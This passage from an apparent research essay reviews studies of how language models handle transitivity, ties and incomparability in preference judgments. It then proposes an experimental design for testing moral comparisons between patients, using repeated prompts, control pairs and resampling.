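The test is only informative if a model says "cannot be compared" for the right reason. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) examined a simpler ability in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave models some of a person's preferences, such as "a over b" and "b over c", and asked which of two items that person prefers. If a chain of stated preferences connects the items, the answer follows by transitivity. Otherwise, the right answer is that it can't be determined.

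The experiment tested four models, with 30 replies to each type of question. One version of the prompt left the answer open, and a multiple-choice version included "there is not enough information to decide" as an option. The table shows accuracy for lists of 150 stated preferences among 100 items, where the answerable questions required following a chain of length 9.

| Model | No chain, open answer | No chain, option given | Chain exists, open answer | Chain exists, option given |
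|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

When the answer was open-ended, Claude and Gemini tended to pick one of the items even if the list didn't settle the question. In 87% of its mistaken picks, Claude compared how many other items each one beat or lost to. Gemini sometimes assumed that the list contained a typo, and in 40% of its mistaken picks it acknowledged that there was no chain but picked an item anyway.

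GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b made the opposite mistake of stopping the search too early and declaring items incomparable although a chain connected them. Both got every question right when the chain was short (length 3), so their claims of incomparability depended partly on how hard the answer was to find. A model could likewise say that two patients' claims can't be compared when the comparison is merely difficult.

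The explicit option brought all four models to 100% on the questions without an answer. Gemini lost no accuracy on the answerable questions, but Claude fell from 100% to 33% on them because it started using the option there too. Claude's average across the two kinds of question still rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b average 55% with the option, barely better than the 50% a model would get by always saying there isn't enough information. Testing only the questions without an answer would have missed the errors on the answerable ones.

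The models also filled gaps in the stated preferences with a consistent rule. Hosseini and colleagues gave them a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person prefers. The ranking doesn't settle this if, for example, one bundle contains the first and fourth choices and the other the second and third. All four models nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They mostly didn't state this assumption. The rule never produces a cycle, so these answers would pass a forced-choice test of transitivity even though the stated preferences don't support them.

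The models also had trouble with ties. When a person's *k*th place fell inside a group of tied items, the researchers asked whether one of the tied items was in the top *k*, with "uncertain" as a possible answer. GPT-5.2 chose "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, gpt-oss-120b 30% and Gemini never. When asked to list the top *k*, Gemini always broke the tie so that the list had *k* items.

These results come from questions about another person's preferences, which the prompt states, so logic determines the correct reply. They don't measure the models' own moral judgments. In the kidney question, the model has to judge whose claim is stronger, and there is no list to check its answer against. "Not enough information" also differs from "incomparable", because the person in the prompt may well prefer one of two unconnected items even if the list doesn't include that preference. A model could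 be bad at searching through 150 statements and still apply "equal" and "cannot be compared" sensibly to three patients, or the reverse. But the results do show that models can choose a neutral option when it is wrong, so a test on moral triples needs some questions with clear answers.

### The closest measurements so far

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model's declared ties and incomparability claims agree across triples of moral options. Existing studies each cover part of the question.

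Wasson and colleagues tested moral triples directly, but the models had to name one violation as worse. Allowing a neutral answer could help explain their results for Llama 4, which had 11 cyclic triples out of 35 after averaging over all blocks and both orders. Seven items can produce at most 14. If Llama 4's judgments place many of those principles about equal in importance, most of these cycles could turn into ties when the format allows them. If its judgments conflict, the cycles should remain. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which studies the use of language models to set priorities in triage, cites earlier evidence that intransitive judgments are more common between items of similar quality. This supports the first explanation, but only as a general pattern.

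Ajayi and colleagues came closest to a small improvement test. They used a ladder of seven versions of each statement, in which each step strengthens one property. They kept only ladders that passed three checks, one of which was that another model preferred the higher step at least 95% of the time.

A model passes their test if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. The test can't detect ties or incomparability because it forces the model to choose. A completely insensitive model would also pass, since always answering "A" gives a win rate of 50% at every step. A flat stretch in the middle of an otherwise rising curve is more interesting because it could mean that the improvement didn't settle the comparison. Rerunning the ladders with "equal" and "cannot be compared" as extra answers might be the quickest way to get a first result.

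Work on other subjects often leaves ties out. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) defines a preferential ranking as a strict partial order and excludes ties "for simplicity". Karnysheva and colleagues did allow indifference, when they had models choose which of 40 objects would be most relevant to a driver in each of 23 situations. For Gemini Pro, their scoring method sorted the objects into about 18 groups per situation, while their merging method produced only about 2. (A second figure in the paper puts the scoring result for Gemini at 6.56.)

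The two methods would give identical groups if the verdicts formed a weak order, so the difference between the groups is evidence that they didn't. It doesn't show how many triples failed, because a single verdict that links the bottom of a ranking back to the top can merge everything between them. The researchers also recorded indifference when the model picked a different object after the order of the objects was reversed, so some of the ties were just inconsistent choices. The models are old, and remembering an umbrella isn't a moral choice, but the same comparison of two groupings would work on moral data without extra resources.

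### A design for moral triples

A direct test could use 30 scenarios like the kidney question. Each would have three versions of one patient that differ only by small improvements, as E, C and A do, and one patient like B who is better than they are in one respect and worse in another. Each scenario would then have six pairs and four triples, three of which include the patient like B.

The model would choose from five answers: the first patient, the second patient, "their claims are equally strong", "neither claim is stronger, but they are not equal", and "I decline to compare them". The researcher should ask about each pair 20 times in each order, in separate conversations and within one session, and vary where the neutral answers appear in the list. Chawla and colleagues also reworded their prompts without changing the meaning and gave the options random identifiers, and both controls would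 be useful here. The main experiment would take 7,200 replies per model (30 × 6 × 40), compared with about 420,000 for the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues.

Each scenario also needs two control pairs, which add 2,400 replies. In one, the patients are identical except for their names, so "equally strong" is the right answer. In the other, one patient is younger and has more children, so a model that gives weight to both should choose that patient. A model that answers "not equal, but neither is stronger" for the second pair is overusing that answer, as Claude did with its extra option. There is no control for incomparability, because philosophers don't agree on any example of it.

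A pair gets a verdict if more than half of its 40 replies agree and the same answer leads in both orders. Repetition matters more for triples than for single pairs because all three pairs need a majority. An answer with a true share of 60% will win a majority of 40 replies about 87% of the time, so only about 66% of triples would have all three majorities. With a true share of 70%, about 98% would. Pairs without a stable verdict should stay blank, because counting them as ties would treat an unstable answer as a judgment of equality.

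The analysis then has three parts:

1. Among triples where every pair has a verdict, count how many of the 64 patterns are consistent, and report chains with a gap separately.
2. Compare the result with chance. Shuffle the verdicts that involve B between scenarios, but only among pairs at the same step of the ladder, and recompute the pass rate many times. This keeps the share of each answer and breaks the connection between answers about the same patients.
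3. Take the pairs that first got "equally strong" and those that first got "neither is stronger, but they are not equal". Compare how often one small improvement produces a winner in each group.

The third part tests whether the two neutral answers mean different things. Exact ties should break nearly every time, while incomparable pairs should often stay unranked. If 45 of 50 ties break and 25 of 50 incomparable pairs do, the 40-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points. If both groups break at about the same rate, the model probably uses the two phrases interchangeably, and the researcher should merge them into a "no winner" verdict and go back to the 27 patterns.

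Triples from the same scenario share pairs and patients, so their results aren't independent, and the researcher should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole scenarios. It may be wider than 16 points if several of the 50 pairs come from one scenario. Thirty scenarios might also be too few if a model rarely uses one of the neutral answers. A small pilot would show this before the researcher pays for the full set.
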